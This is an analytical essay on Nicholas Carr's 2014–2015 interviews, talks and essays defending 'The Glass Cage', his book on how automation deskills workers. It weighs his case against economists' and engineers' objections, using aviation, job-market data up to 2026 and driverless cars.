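# Nicholas Carr's defence of "The Glass Cage" in interviews, talks and debates, 2014–2015

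## What Carr argued in public, and where

Nicholas Carr is an American writer on technology and culture. He was executive editor of the *Harvard Business Review*, which he joined in 1997, according to Lucas's *The Critical Net Critic*. His best-known book, *The Shallows* (2010), is about how the internet affects thought and attention, and was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize. In September 2014 W. W. Norton published his next book, *The Glass Cage: Automation and Us*, about what happens to people when software takes over their work. The title plays on "glass cockpit", the pilots' term for a flight deck where computer screens have replaced dials.

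Carr argues that people who hand demanding work to software tend to lose the skill to do it, pay less attention to what is going on around them, and enjoy the rest of the job less. He does not think this is inevitable, because designers choose which parts of a task to leave to the person.

In Porchlight Books' *A Q&A with Nicholas Carr*, Carr defines "automation" broadly, as any use of a computer to do work that people used to do themselves, in private life as well as in paid jobs. The definition covers both factory robots and spoken driving directions. In the same interview he separates two debates about automation. One is about how many jobs there will be, which is mostly the economists' subject. The other, which he cares about most in the book, is about what the jobs will be like. He argues that software does more "deskilling" than "upskilling". Deskilling is the loss of skill in a worker,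 or of skilled content in a job, when a machine takes over the demanding parts.

Carr began making this case in public well before the book came out, with a long essay in the November 2013 issue of *The Atlantic*. On 29 September 2014 he appeared on two radio programmes. For NPR's *Hands-Free, Mind-Free*, the presenter Robert Siegel picked him up from his Washington hotel in a Mercedes that could steer and brake itself in traffic. In New York, Leonard Lopate interviewed him for WNYC's *What Are We Giving Up for the Convenience of Technology?* (2014). The tour list on his blog (Carr, 2014) has twelve stops between 30 September and 5 November. The first is a conversation with the law professor Tim Wu at the 92nd Street Y in New York, and two events are listed for 8 October, a talk at Google's headquarters and an evening at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco.

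Google was the least likely of these audiences, but Carr told Shank (2014) in an email interview, *Nicholas Carr Glass Cage Automation Will Hurt Society in Long Run*, that nearly everyone there was willing to consider his view. *The Wall Street Journal* ran his essay "Automation Makes Us Dumb" on 21 November 2014. An essay in *The Guardian* followed in January 2015, then more radio interviews and a formal debate. The paperback came out that September.

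### How a pilot gets rusty

The story Carr told most often on this tour was about airline pilots. The fullest version is in his *Atlantic* essay *All Can Be Lost* (Carr, 2013).

On a typical passenger flight, Carr writes, a human pilot holds the controls for about three minutes and spends much of the remaining time watching screens and entering data. Because the autopilot software hardly ever fails, pilots come to trust it and their attention drifts, which psychologists call automation complacency. Research going back to the radar operators of the Second World War found that people struggle to concentrate on a steady display for more than half an hour. Carr draws here on Lisanne Bainbridge, an engineering psychologist at University College London, who described the problem in 1983. Designers consider human operators unreliable, so they leave operators only the monitoring, which is the part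 humans do worst.

People who trust a machine may also accept its output over their own senses, training or other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Carr illustrates this with an example from radiology. Software that highlights suspicious areas on a mammogram usually helps the radiologist find disease, but the radiologist may then skim the areas without highlights and miss an early tumour.

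Carr also argues that people stop practising when software takes over. He draws on the "generation effect", the finding that people remember words much better when they have to call them to mind than when they read them. Psychologists first noticed it in the late 1970s in studies of vocabulary. Carr extends it to skill in general, arguing that expertise comes from doing a hard thing over and over, and that software takes away the hard part.

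An autopilot can switch itself off when something goes wrong, as happened in two crashes in 2009. In February, a commuter flight was approaching Buffalo, New York, when the control yoke began to shudder, a warning that the plane was losing lift. The autopilot disconnected. The captain, Marvin Renslow, pulled back on the yoke when he should have pushed it forward, and the plane stalled. Fifty people died, one of them on the ground. Less than four months later, ice caused false airspeed readings on an Air France jet over the Atlantic. Its autopilot disengaged, and the pilot at the controls kept pulling the nose up until the plane fell into the sea with 228 people on board. Carr thinks the loss of skill reinforces itself, because people who lose their skills become "even more dependent on the system", as he told The World, a public-radio programme.

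The two crashes are consistent with this account but do not prove it. In the passages Carr quotes about Buffalo, the investigators cite pilot error and "startle and confusion", and say that the captain's inputs were inconsistent with his training, but they do not say that he had flown too little by hand. It is also unclear which skills fade. Inside Science reported on a simulator study, led by the psychologist Stephen Casner, in which 16 airline pilots flew routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400. Casner distinguished hand-eye skills, which tend to last once learned well, from the thinking skills pilots need to troubleshoot and keep track of where the plane is. A United captain whom Carr quotes said "We're forgetting how to fly." Casner's distinction suggests that pilots are more likely to forget how to work out what the aircraft is doing, which seems to describe the Air France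 disaster better than a loss of hand-eye skill does.

Carr told NPR that flying had become much safer with autopilots, and in *The Atlantic* he listed some reasons: they reduce fatigue, warn of problems early and can keep a plane in the air if the crew is disabled. But he argued that the overall decline in crashes hides a new type of accident, in which a crew suddenly has to take over and makes mistakes. Some reviewers thought the safety record refuted him. The review in *The New Atlantis* answered that this misses his point about how the relation between pilot and plane has changed, and added that pilots praise the technology but worry about their own talents.

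That answer seems fair as far as it goes, but given the concession, the example can show only a harm within a large net gain. To support a complaint about how airlines automate, Carr also has to show that a different division of work would keep the gain and avoid the harm.

### "Automation Makes Us Dumb"

*Automation Makes Us Dumb*, in The Wall Street Journal, is the most compact statement of Carr's case and drew the most hostile response. Udgam School reprinted nearly all of the text as *Automation Makes Us Dumber*.

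Carr opens with the years after the Second World War, when manufacturers expected automatic machinery to free workers from routine chores and give them better jobs. In the 1950s James Bright, a Harvard Business School professor, visited factories, refineries and bakeries to see whether this was happening, and found that the machines more often left workers with duller and less demanding jobs. Carr's example is the metalworker whom an automated milling machine turned into "a pusher of buttons". Bright raised the issue in *Does automation raise skill requirements?* (1958), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, the magazine that Carr later helped to run.

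Bright sorted machinery into 17 levels, from the bare hand to equipment that corrects its own performance, and charted what each level required of the operator. He called the resulting curve a hump. On levels 1 to 4 the worker controls the tool, and the skill required rises. A man with a file needs dexterity, but a man with a power tool has to become a machinist. From level 5 the machine has its own mechanical control, and the total skill required begins to fall. On the top six levels almost every indicator drops steeply, many to nil, and the operator ends up as "a sort of watchman". The Marxist writer Harry Braverman quotes Bright's finding at length in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*.

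He also checked the common reassurance that automatic plants need more skilled mechanics. At one plant, 80 of the 700 maintenance workers were electricians, and only about a tenth of those electricians needed special electronic skill. In the most automatic small refinery in the United States in 1954, maintenance workers made up 21 per cent of the workforce, compared with 50 to 60 per cent in conventional refineries. Other plants, however, enlarged their maintenance staffs substantially.

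Carr's essay describes only the downhill side of Bright's hump, where more automation lowers the skill a job requires. This omission matters because Carr then says that the effect Bright saw in factories is now reaching pilots, doctors and architects. In Bright's scheme, a tool that the user controls raises the skill required, so whether a piece of professional software deskills anyone should depend on how much control it takes over. Bright also measured what jobs required and did not test whether individual workers got worse at anything, so Carr needs other evidence for that.

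The best evidence again comes from aviation. In 2007 Matthew Ebbatson, then a doctoral student at Cranfield University in Britain, had a group of airline pilots land a Boeing jet with a crippled engine in rough weather, in a simulator. He measured fine points of their handling, such as how precisely they held their airspeed, and compared the results with their flight records. The pilots who had recently flown more by hand did better. Ebbatson concluded that without fairly frequent practice, flying skills decay "quite rapidly" towards the edge of what is tolerable. The study measured working professionals directly, which is rare in the essay, but Carr gives neither the number of pilots nor the strength of the link. The link is also only a correlation, and pilots who fly by hand whenever they can may have been better at it to begin with. Carr also cites a late 2013 report by a task force of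 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, which documented a growing link between crashes and overreliance on automation. The agency was by then urging airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often.

The essay next describes an experiment at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. It says only that people who worked with basic software developed better strategies and made fewer mistakes than people whose software gave them a lot of help, and that the second group would often "aimlessly click around" when a problem got tricky. The *Atlantic* essay gives the details and names the psychologist, Christof van Nimwegen. He used a version of an old logic puzzle in which the player ferries five yellow and five blue balls across a river, at most three at a time, without ever letting one colour outnumber the other in the boat or on the banks. One group had software that showed which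 moves were legal, and the other had no help. The group with help was faster at first, but the other group overtook it as the test went on. When van Nimwegen brought everybody back eight months later, the people who had worked without help finished the puzzle almost twice as fast as the others.

This striking result concerns beginners who never learned something, but Carr uses it in an argument about experts who forget. The *Atlantic* essay cites a study closer to real work, in which Australian researchers tested the expertise of accountants at three international firms. Two of the firms had advanced software that recommended which business risks to include in a client's audit file. Accountants at the third had to choose the risks from a list themselves, and they showed a significantly stronger understanding of the different forms of risk. However, the third firm may have hired or trained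 its people differently, which could explain the difference.

The medical evidence is weaker. In 2007 and 2008, Timothy Hoff, a professor at SUNY Albany, interviewed more than 75 primary-care doctors in upstate New York who had all adopted computerised systems. They felt that the software was impoverishing their understanding of patients, but Hoff did not test their diagnoses. Beth Lown of Harvard Medical School and her student wrote in 2012 that doctors who follow the prompts on a screen may stop following the patient's story, which is more a warning than a finding. Carr's last medical example is the single case of Thomas Eric Duncan, the first person to die of Ebola in the United States, whom a Dallas hospital had misdiagnosed. Three researchers argued in the journal *Diagnosis* that the hospital's digital record templates had probably encouraged a kind of tunnel vision.

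On architecture, Carr relies mainly on the opinions of architects and design professors, who think that using computers too early in a project leads to blander buildings. He also refers to psychological studies that support sketching by hand, but does not describe any of them.

Of the work Carr names in the newspaper essay, only Ebbatson's study and the Utrecht experiment measured how well people performed, and neither measured intelligence. Both support the modest claim that people get worse at what they stop practising and learn less when a program does the thinking.

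### The remedy, and the headline

Carr blames the design approach that ergonomists call technology-centred automation. Designers first ask what the computer can do, then give it as much of the job as possible. The person gets the rest, typically data entry and watching displays. The person's skills then fade and mistakes follow, and the designers respond by giving the person even less to do.

Carr instead recommends human-centred automation, which keeps the person active and in practice. The software takes over routines that the operator has already mastered, and otherwise supplies fresh information, warns of the unexpected and helps correct common errors of judgement. Cockpit computers could return control to the pilot from time to time during a flight. In *The Atlantic*, Carr specifies frequent but irregular intervals, so that the pilot never knows when the next turn will come. Software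 for doctors and accountants could wait until the professional has formed a view before offering suggestions. Carr told Shank that most of the research he had seen favours this order for reading mammograms, though it takes a little more time. He is also enthusiastic about "adaptive automation", in which sensors monitor the operator's mental and physical state, and the system takes work away from someone who is struggling and gives more to someone who is getting bored.

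Carr cites no trial of the cockpit proposal, only the expectation that it "could make flying even safer". He also recommends warnings, which is in slight tension with what he told NPR about "alert fatigue", in which people who get too many warnings start dismissing them.

A bigger difficulty is who would pay for it. In the newspaper essay, Carr says the change needs no technical breakthrough, just "a shift in priorities". A year earlier, in *The Atlantic*, he had been gloomier, writing that learning is inefficient and that businesses seeking productivity and profit would rarely accept the trade-off. Braverman had drawn a harsher conclusion from the same factory studies. He thought that machinery could just as well be run by workers who had mastered its engineering, and that employers prevent this because dividing the labour suits them. On that view, engineers cannot fix the problem with better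 design principles, because they don't make the decisions. Carr's answers to Shank come closer to this view. He says that hospital "bean-counters" sometimes overrule the doctors to save a few minutes, and that society should venerate workers more and capitalists less.

This programme does not oppose automation in principle, though a reader who saw only the headline would not guess that. The subheading, which Enough Room's *Computers Are Dumbing Down Professionals, Restraint Needed In Programming* (2014) preserves, also strongly describes human intelligence as "withering", but it promises a solution. The text is more tentative, with more uses of "may" and "seems". The headline still reflects what Carr wrote, since his second paragraph says that smart software "seems to be dumbing us down". Within two days the economist Joshua Gans had tweeted that he assumed Carr owned no dishwasher, one of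 several jibes collected in The Frailest Thing's *Silencing the Heretics* (2014).

Carr objected to excessive automation, not to labour-saving machines such as dishwashers. He told NPR in September that "the lesson isn't that automation is bad", and that the skill lies in knowing when to stop taking control away from people. In Modern Notion Daily's *When It Comes to Automation, Have We Gone Too Far?*, a podcast interview from around the time of the paperback, he said that automation had helped society in innumerable ways but might now have gone past the "sweet spot".

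## The economists' objection: automation leads to better work

An economist could agree with everything Carr says about pilots and still think his wider worry is misplaced. In the standard economic account, labour-saving machines make goods cheaper. People then buy more of those goods or spend the savings on something else, and the extra demand creates new jobs, often better than the old ones. Carr calls the belief that this always happens the myth of the "endless ladder".

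The best-known versions of the objection responded to a general fear of job losses rather than to Carr. That fear was widespread when his book came out. The reviewer of *The Glass Cage* in The New York Review of Books recalls a September 2013 prediction by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, that machines could take nearly half of all American jobs within twenty years.

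In June 2014 Marc Andreessen, an American software engineer and investor, responded to such fears in a *Financial Times* column. Ecological Headstand's *Supply Creates Its Own Demon* (2014), a hostile blog post, preserves the column's opening. Andreessen calls the fear "textbook Luddism" and says it relies on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so any work done by machines must be lost to workers. He cites the economist Milton Friedman for the opposite view, that human wants are infinite and there is always more to do.

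Andreessen made the same case at greater length on Twitter. He argues that anyone who thinks this time is different has to believe either that new wants will stop appearing or that most people will be unable to adapt to the work those wants bring. He thinks human nature and 200 years of history rule out the first. On the second, an economist friend had told him that most people are like horses, with only their manual labour to offer, but Andreessen doesn't believe it. He grants that displaced workers are a serious problem, and recommends education, freer markets and a "vigorous social safety net". But he thinks that slowing technology down to preserve jobs would punish consumers, who get better and cheaper products from it.

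The economist Russ Roberts had made a related point in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2011, after President Obama linked cash machines and airport kiosks to job losses. Roberts retold a story in which Friedman visits a canal project in Asia where thousands of workers are digging with shovels. When Friedman asks why there is no earth-moving equipment, an official explains that shovels create more jobs, and Friedman asks why the workers don't use spoons instead.

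If the number of jobs were the goal, worse tools would always be better, which nobody believes. The story is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban excavators, but Carr doesn't want to ban them. He is interested in what the diggers do after the excavators arrive and whether that work is any good, which the story doesn't cover.

A lot of historical evidence supports the optimists. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books writes that when the economy slumped in the twentieth century, commentators repeatedly blamed machines and predicted that the jobs would never return, but they did. President Johnson set up a national commission on automation in 1964, and by the time it reported in 1966 the economy was close to full employment. In the early 1980s unemployment approached 10 per cent amid talk of a robot revolution, but it had halved by the end of the decade.

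None of this explains why the new work should go to people rather than to more machines. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, offered an answer on Roberts's podcast a week after Carr's book tour began. According to the summary of EconTalk's *David Autor on the Future of Work and Polanyi's Paradox* (2014), he drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's insight that people know many things they cannot easily write down or communicate. Machines will have trouble acquiring this "tacit knowledge", so the work that depends on it should stay with people. Autor also argued that the gains from machine productivity will ultimately go to humans. That leaves open which people will benefit, and the conversation ended on how the gains would be distributed.

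### A worked example

Suppose a workshop has 100 workers who make 1,000 chairs a week, which sell for $100 each. A new machine halves the labour needed for each chair, and competition halves the price to $50. If sales rise to 1,500 chairs, the workshop needs only 75 workers. If sales double to 2,000, it needs 100 workers, as before. Employment rises only if sales more than double. At 3,000 chairs, the workshop would employ 150 people.

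The lump-of-labour fallacy is to assume that sales will stay at 1,000, so that 50 workers are no longer needed. But the prediction that sales will more than double is also an assumption. How strongly sales respond to price, which economists call the "elasticity of demand", varies from product to product. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of artificial intelligence and jobs, likewise says in a footnote that when workers in an occupation become more productive, their employment can rise or fall, depending partly on how elastic the demand is for what they produce.

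The objection is strongest when applied to the whole economy rather than just the workshop. When sales reach only 1,500, customers spend $75,000 a week on chairs instead of $100,000. They have $25,000 left over for other things, which somebody has to make. So the 25 displaced workers may find jobs even if nobody wants many more chairs.

That works out well only if the displaced workers can do the other jobs, those jobs need people, and the price falls. If the owner lowers it only to $75, sales still have to double to keep all 100 workers employed, but with only half the price cut to attract buyers. The owner keeps the rest of the savings as profit. He will presumably spend or invest it, but perhaps not on anything that employs chair-makers.

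### Carr's reply

Carr gave his fullest answer in *The myth of the endless ladder*, a post on his blog, Rough Type, in spring 2014. He was responding to Annie Lowrey, an economics reporter who had written in *The New York Times Magazine* that automation is a virtuous cycle because it frees people for "higher-value tasks".

Carr asks who gets the value. Employers measure it in productivity and profit, workers measure it in skill and satisfaction, and these often conflict. A machine can raise productivity by reducing the number of workers, or by reducing the skill a job requires and therefore the pay. In both cases the remaining work is worth more to the employer, but in the second the worker is plainly worse off. He supports this with the rise and fall in skill that Bright found in factories. Here he mentions both the rise and the fall, unlike in his later newspaper essay.

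This seems right about the wording, since Lowrey's phrase does conflate the two kinds of value. But it doesn't show whether the typical job has become better or worse, because a worker whose old job gets worse may leave it for a better one.

Carr knows this, and most of the post is about it. He accepts that industrial machinery eventually created large numbers of good jobs, in almost exactly the way the chair example describes. Mechanised production lowered prices, demand rose, and manufacturers hired people to run and repair the machines, manage the factories, design the products and keep the books. The growing middle class then wanted more teachers, nurses, architects and pilots. But Carr thinks all this depended on "the limited capacity of industrial machinery to take over human work". A highly mechanised factory still needed many people to tend it, and machines could not do most white-collar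 work. Computers can do much more, so nobody can assume that the cycle will repeat.

This is Carr's best argument, and the charge of a lump-of-labour fallacy doesn't touch it. He does not assume a fixed amount of work. He can agree with Friedman that wants are infinite and still ask whether satisfying them will take many people. Andreessen's two options leave this possibility out: new wants keep appearing, people are perfectly able to adapt, and a machine does the new work anyway because it is cheaper. To rule that out, an optimist needs something like Autor's claim about tacit knowledge, which is a claim about what machines can't do and could turn out to be false. (The author of Ecological Headstand, who has published scholarly articles on the history of the lump-of-labour charge, goes further and calls the fallacy itself phony. He traces its spread to anti-union writing of the 1830s.)

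Carr is less persuasive about motives. He objects that optimists write as though technology wanted to help, when only people want things, and the people who build and buy machines mostly want to make money. He writes that jobs have always been a by-product of the market. An economist would agree, but Adam Smith argued that such by-products can be good even when nobody intends them, so employers' motives don't settle whether automation leads to better work.

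### Who gets the money

Carr also claims that computers are particularly good at "concentrating wealth rather than spreading it". He repeats this in *Nicholas Carr on Computers, Toilet Technology, the Hollowing-Out of the Middle Class*, an interview about the book in The Baffler. He says there that machines have always taken some jobs and created others, and that until recently the gains in productivity spread through the economy. With computers, he says, those gains have gone as profits to "a relatively small number of people".

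Andreessen expected the reverse. In his tweets he predicted that by 2020 nearly everyone would have a smartphone, a computer and broadband, and therefore a share in the "means of production". Mother Jones' *What Marc Andreessen Gets Wrong About Our Future Robot Overlords* quotes a reply from the technologist Alex Payne, who points out that owning a smartphone is very different from owning a robot factory or a data centre. Payne's objection seems decisive against that particular argument, because a phone gives its owner useful access to markets but no share of the profits from the machine that replaced her.

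It is harder to say whether software concentrated the wealth. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books reports that American real wages had been stagnant for four decades while corporate profits soared, and that six of the fifteen richest Americans owned digital technology companies. But another six were members of the Walton family, who own Walmart. The reviewer says that Walmart's automated stock-keeping helped, but also that its workers were paid so little that they cost less than warehouse robots. A fortune built on low wages supports Carr's suspicion of employers more than it supports his theory about computers.

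In one of his thought experiments, Andreessen imagines machines supplying housing, food, energy and health care free of charge, with no jobs left in those fields, and people devoting themselves to art, science and exploration. Here he no longer promises better jobs, only that people won't need them. The same reviewer reports that Carr has a separate reason to doubt this. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi found that people were happier and felt more fulfilled at work than in their leisure hours. If that is right, free goods would not make up for the loss of work, though the finding is about people who live in a world of jobs and might not hold in the one Andreessen imagines.

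### The number of jobs and the quality of jobs

Carr's claim that computers will reduce the number of good jobs needs different evidence from his claim about the quality of work. The second claim could be true even at full employment.

Carr made his claim about the number of jobs with many reservations. In the blog post he said a wave of great new jobs was not impossible, and that "no one knows what the future's going to bring". He told The Baffler that labour markets are very hard to predict, that technology is only one influence on them, and that the previous year or two had shown how much the ordinary business cycle still mattered. He still expected "more erosion in the number and quality of jobs" as computers took over analysis and judgement.

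After these concessions, Carr is claiming only that nobody should take the ladder for granted, which is hard to dispute. But he also makes a stronger claim in the post, that it "seems pretty clear now" that the new capability of machines is one of the main reasons for persistently weak demand for workers. This diagnosis of the American economy in 2014 did not hold up well. Unemployment was already below 6 per cent by the time The New York Review of Books covered the book.

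Carr's remark in the interview about the "hollowing-out" of middle-class work also needs qualifying. Autor had been closely associated with that idea, but in a paper of August 2014 he conceded that the pattern he had found in the 1980s and 1990s stopped after 2000, according to CEPR's *David Autor Discovers the Rebirth of Middle Skill Jobs* (2014). Most jobs created since then had been at the bottom end. This is a problem for Carr's account of the disappearing middle, and a bigger one for the view that workers were moving up into better jobs.

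The Baffler's interviewer raised the best objection to Carr's claim about the quality of work, pointing out that much physical work has been painful and unsafe and that machines now pick the cotton once picked by hand. Carr replied that he opposed inhumane conditions but that they were a different subject. He was writing about whether a tool draws people into the world and develops their talents or turns them into "observers who watch monitors".

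Carr concedes too little in that answer. If machines abolish many miserable jobs, the average job improves, even if some skilled jobs get duller. His evidence comes almost entirely from occupations that were interesting to begin with, such as flying and medicine, so it can show that software makes good jobs worse but not that work as a whole is getting worse. To show that, he would also have to count the miserable jobs that machines abolished, such as cotton-picking.

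### The labour market in 2026

Twelve years on, machines can do far more of the work that Carr was worried about. The most detailed evidence on what has happened to American jobs comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. The economists find no widespread displacement, which favours Andreessen on the number of jobs.

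These figures are an imperfect test of the endless ladder. The main sample contains only firms that were present throughout the period, and such firms tend to grow faster than average. It also leaves out any company founded after January 2021, where some of the new kinds of work ought to appear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their results for young workers hold when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but they warn that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses.

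The results for young workers are much less comforting. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the three least exposed. Relative to the least exposed groups, employment in the most exposed groups is therefore down 19 per cent (89 compared with 110 for every 100 young workers at the start). The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. It has opened mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed the ones they had.

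It is not certain that AI caused this. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in 2025. That now looks like a poor explanation, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The study's own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), lists other doubts. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the effect is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Researchers at SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, note that others have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. But the full paper acknowledges that results vary across the wider research, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not regard any single study, including their own, as definitive.

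One further finding in the payroll data gives Carr some support. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to complement their own work. That fits his view that the division of labour between person and machine matters more than the amount of technology. But Carr's main subject was whether work becomes duller, and the study's data on headcount and base pay don't show whether that has happened to the people who kept their jobs.

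This evidence fits Autor's argument about tacit knowledge fairly well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach. It has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Autor has remained optimistic, arguing on the podcast Pitchfork Economics that AI could extend people's expertise and help rebuild the middle class if the gains are broadly shared.

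But people acquire tacit knowledge through practice, mentoring and repeated exposure to real situations, which for most of them starts in a junior job. If firms stop hiring juniors because software handles the codified part of the work, they will eventually run short of experienced people. The data do not yet show such a shortage, and firms may find other ways to train beginners. If they don't, Carr's argument about lost practice will also apply to people who were never hired.

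## The engineers' objection: improve the machine

In Carr's favourite example, a plane crashes after the autopilot hands control to a pilot who is out of practice. Carr concludes that pilots should fly by hand more often. An engineer can argue from the same crashes that if the handover is the dangerous moment, the remedy is software that never hands over. Once such software exists, safety no longer depends on whether anyone on board can still fly.

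### Removing the driver

Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, applied this reasoning to cars in the 99% Invisible podcast episode *Johnnycab (Automation Paradox, pt. 2)*. He thought a steering wheel creates an expectation that the person behind it will use it. Taking the wheel away lets the designer "remove a part of the system that you can't design". In 2014 Google began building small two-seaters meant to have no wheel or pedals. The prototypes had removable controls because California law required that a human be able to drive them.

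The episode's producers blame human error for more than 90 per cent of car accidents, and they point out that at least 30,000 Americans had died on the roads every year since the 1950s. They also describe how the reporter Steve Henn rode through roadworks in one of Google's older test cars. He and the Google staff were chatting and didn't see a construction worker flip his handheld sign from "slow" to "stop", but the car detected the change and braked hard.

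Nadine Sarter, a human-factors engineer, disagreed with Urmson. She wanted automation to be "a team player", with a driver on board who could intervene. Raj Rajkumar, who worked on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, shared Urmson's goal but wanted to reach it gradually. His car beeped at drivers who looked away from the road. He expected software to take over one driving situation after another for 10 to 20 years, until the last step was hardly noticeable.

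Carr's evidence counts more against Rajkumar's gradual route than against Urmson's. On the gradual route, drivers spend years supervising software that almost always works, which people do badly. A warning beep can bring their eyes back to the road but gives them no practice at driving. Urmson's route avoids both problems, as long as the software is good enough before the steering wheel is removed.

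Urmson said he still felt comforted by having a pilot on a plane. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor, was less sure that this made sense. Replying to Carr's *Atlantic* essay on the website of The New Atlantis, he suggested that the mistake in Carr's crash story might have been programming the software to return responsibility to the pilots at all. Perhaps, he argued, machines are simply better at flying, and engineers should work on improving them further. Jacobs presented this counterargument as not obviously wrong, but did not quite endorse it.

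In *De-skilling*, the programmer Vivek Haldar proposed a middle option in which pilots would fly all commercial jets remotely from a "flight center" on the ground, as Air Force crews in Nevada fly drones overseas. The pilots would be busy for their whole shift, and a roomful of colleagues could help in an emergency. Haldar thought the main obstacle would be persuading passengers to board.

The proposal would fix the lack of practice. A pilot on the ground who did only the three minutes of hand flying in each of 20 typical flights would get an hour of it in a shift. But it might make the other half of the problem worse, because a ground pilot who joined a flight in trouble would first have to work out what the plane was doing, which is probably the skill that fades fastest. The ground crew would also have received the same false airspeed readings that confused the Air France pilots.

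### Carr's two worries

In a November 2014 Computerworld interview, *How automation could take your skills -- and your job*, Carr separated his practical worry from his philosophical one. The practical worry is that, for the foreseeable future, experts and computers will share responsibility, and people with rusty skills will make mistakes when the computer fails. The philosophical worry is that programmers are trying to spare people the "hard work in the real world" in which they find meaning.

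Better machines could remove Carr's practical worry entirely, so he defended it by predicting that they would not arrive soon. In *Are we becoming too reliant on computers?*, published in *The Guardian* in January 2015, Carr (2015) called Google's car an amazing achievement but dismissed the company's 2010 prediction that fully autonomous cars would be on sale by the end of the decade. He wrote that the software still could not handle detours, leaf-covered roads or gesturing policemen, and that a car able to handle 99 per cent of situations would still be a long way from full autonomy. In city traffic, he argued, "a watchful, adept human" would still have a place in the driver's seat. He was a little more flexible in a 2016 interview with CIO, where he said that full automation would take decades but that he could imagine a Google car working as a taxi "in certain situations".

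He also questioned whether removing the driver removes the error. In *Insert human here*, a blog post introducing his May 2015 *New York Times* op-ed, he argues that handing work to a machine moves human agency, and its potential for error, into the machine's workings, where it stays hidden until something goes wrong. The op-ed, *Why Robots Need Us* (Carr, 2015), parts of which survive in a blog repost, concludes that people should treat computers as partners with complementary abilities, not as replacements.

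Carr is right that programmers make mistakes too, but it doesn't follow that they make as many as drivers do. Every car with the same faulty software will repeat the error, but engineers who find it can correct the whole fleet at once, whereas each new teenager has to learn to drive from the beginning. This seems to be a stronger reason to test and inspect the software more strictly than to keep a steering wheel.

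Carr made a related point about morality in his MediaShift interview with Shank. She quoted the book's line that a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner "makes no distinction between a dust bunny and an insect". A person sweeping the floor might spare the insect, but a Roomba's owner has left that decision to a machine, usually without noticing. Carr said people avoid thinking about this because they want the convenience without the guilt. Self-driving cars and battlefield robots will face much harder choices. He thought statistical models could not resolve these, so somebody will have to work out how to give machines moral codes.

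This point holds however good the machine gets. A driverless car has to balance the passenger's time against the risk to a pedestrian, and somebody at the company has decided how. That is a reason to make such decisions openly, but it gives little support to having a human at the wheel, since a driver with half a second to react does not weigh up anything.

### What the freed time is for

Carr expressed the philosophical worry most bluntly when the journalist Kevin Roose asked him whether total automation shouldn't be the goal, since it would make roads safer. *Automation…and then what?*, a blog post from October 2014, records the exchange. Carr agreed that engineers should work towards giving people that option. But he said many people enjoy driving, one of the rare times when they can relax and be in control. Looking only at safety and efficiency leaves that out. He asked of a perfectly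 efficient and safe society, "Who the hell wants to live in that society?"

That month Carr took the same message to Google, where Peter Norvig, one of the company's research directors, introduced him. According to Shank, Carr told the audience that he had started out as a technology journalist who wrote about new products without asking whether they were necessary. A reader commenting on Carr's blog post about the talk took its message to be that people find fulfilment in doing work rather than delegating it, and suspected that Carr had held back stronger prescriptions to avoid antagonising his hosts.

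Jacobs had already found a difficulty with this argument in his reply to the *Atlantic* essay. He was learning his way around Waco by trying different routes to work, and a self-driving car would take that away. But he might learn more about the town if he could look out of the window instead of watching the traffic, or he might spend the trip in prayer and arrive a better teacher and colleague. He concluded that he couldn't judge the loss without knowing what he would do with the freedom.

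Carr answers, in effect, that people use such freedom badly. He told Shank that people get self-absorbed and anxious when things become too easy, and quoted his own line that automation "often frees us from that which makes us feel free". In her emailed question, Shank had described a scene from Laura Ingalls Wilder's *Farmer Boy* in which a father explains why the family threshes its grain by hand in winter when a machine would do it quickly. The father says the machine saves only time, which is no good to someone with nothing to do. Carr wished he had used the passage as an epigraph. But the father's reason holds only because his son has nothing better to do on a stormy day, which is the condition Jacobs set.

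Jacobs moved closer to Carr after reading the whole book. In *The View from the Glass Cage* (2015), he took it as almost certain that going back to full-time human piloting would cost lives, but thought Carr's case did not mainly rest on saving lives. The better example is the Inuit hunters who have come to rely on GPS. Even if they were considerably safer, he wrote, they might not be better off as a people, because learning to navigate was deeply satisfying and bound the generations together. He still allowed that a good enough book might make up for what he would miss in a self-driving car.

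Neither of them addresses who bears the risk. An Inuit hunter who navigates without GPS mostly risks his own life for a skill he values. A driver who enjoys driving also risks the lives of pedestrians, and a pilot's satisfaction matters little to the passengers if it makes the flight less safe. So the philosophical argument is strong when the person who gets the satisfaction also bears the risk. For driving and flying, it can decide the matter only if the human is about as safe as the machine.

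### Driverless cars in 2026

Carr was right that Google would miss its date, but wrong about driverless cars in cities. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars share the streets with ordinary drivers, so Waymo did not need every other car to be automated first, as Carr thought most visions of total automation assumed.

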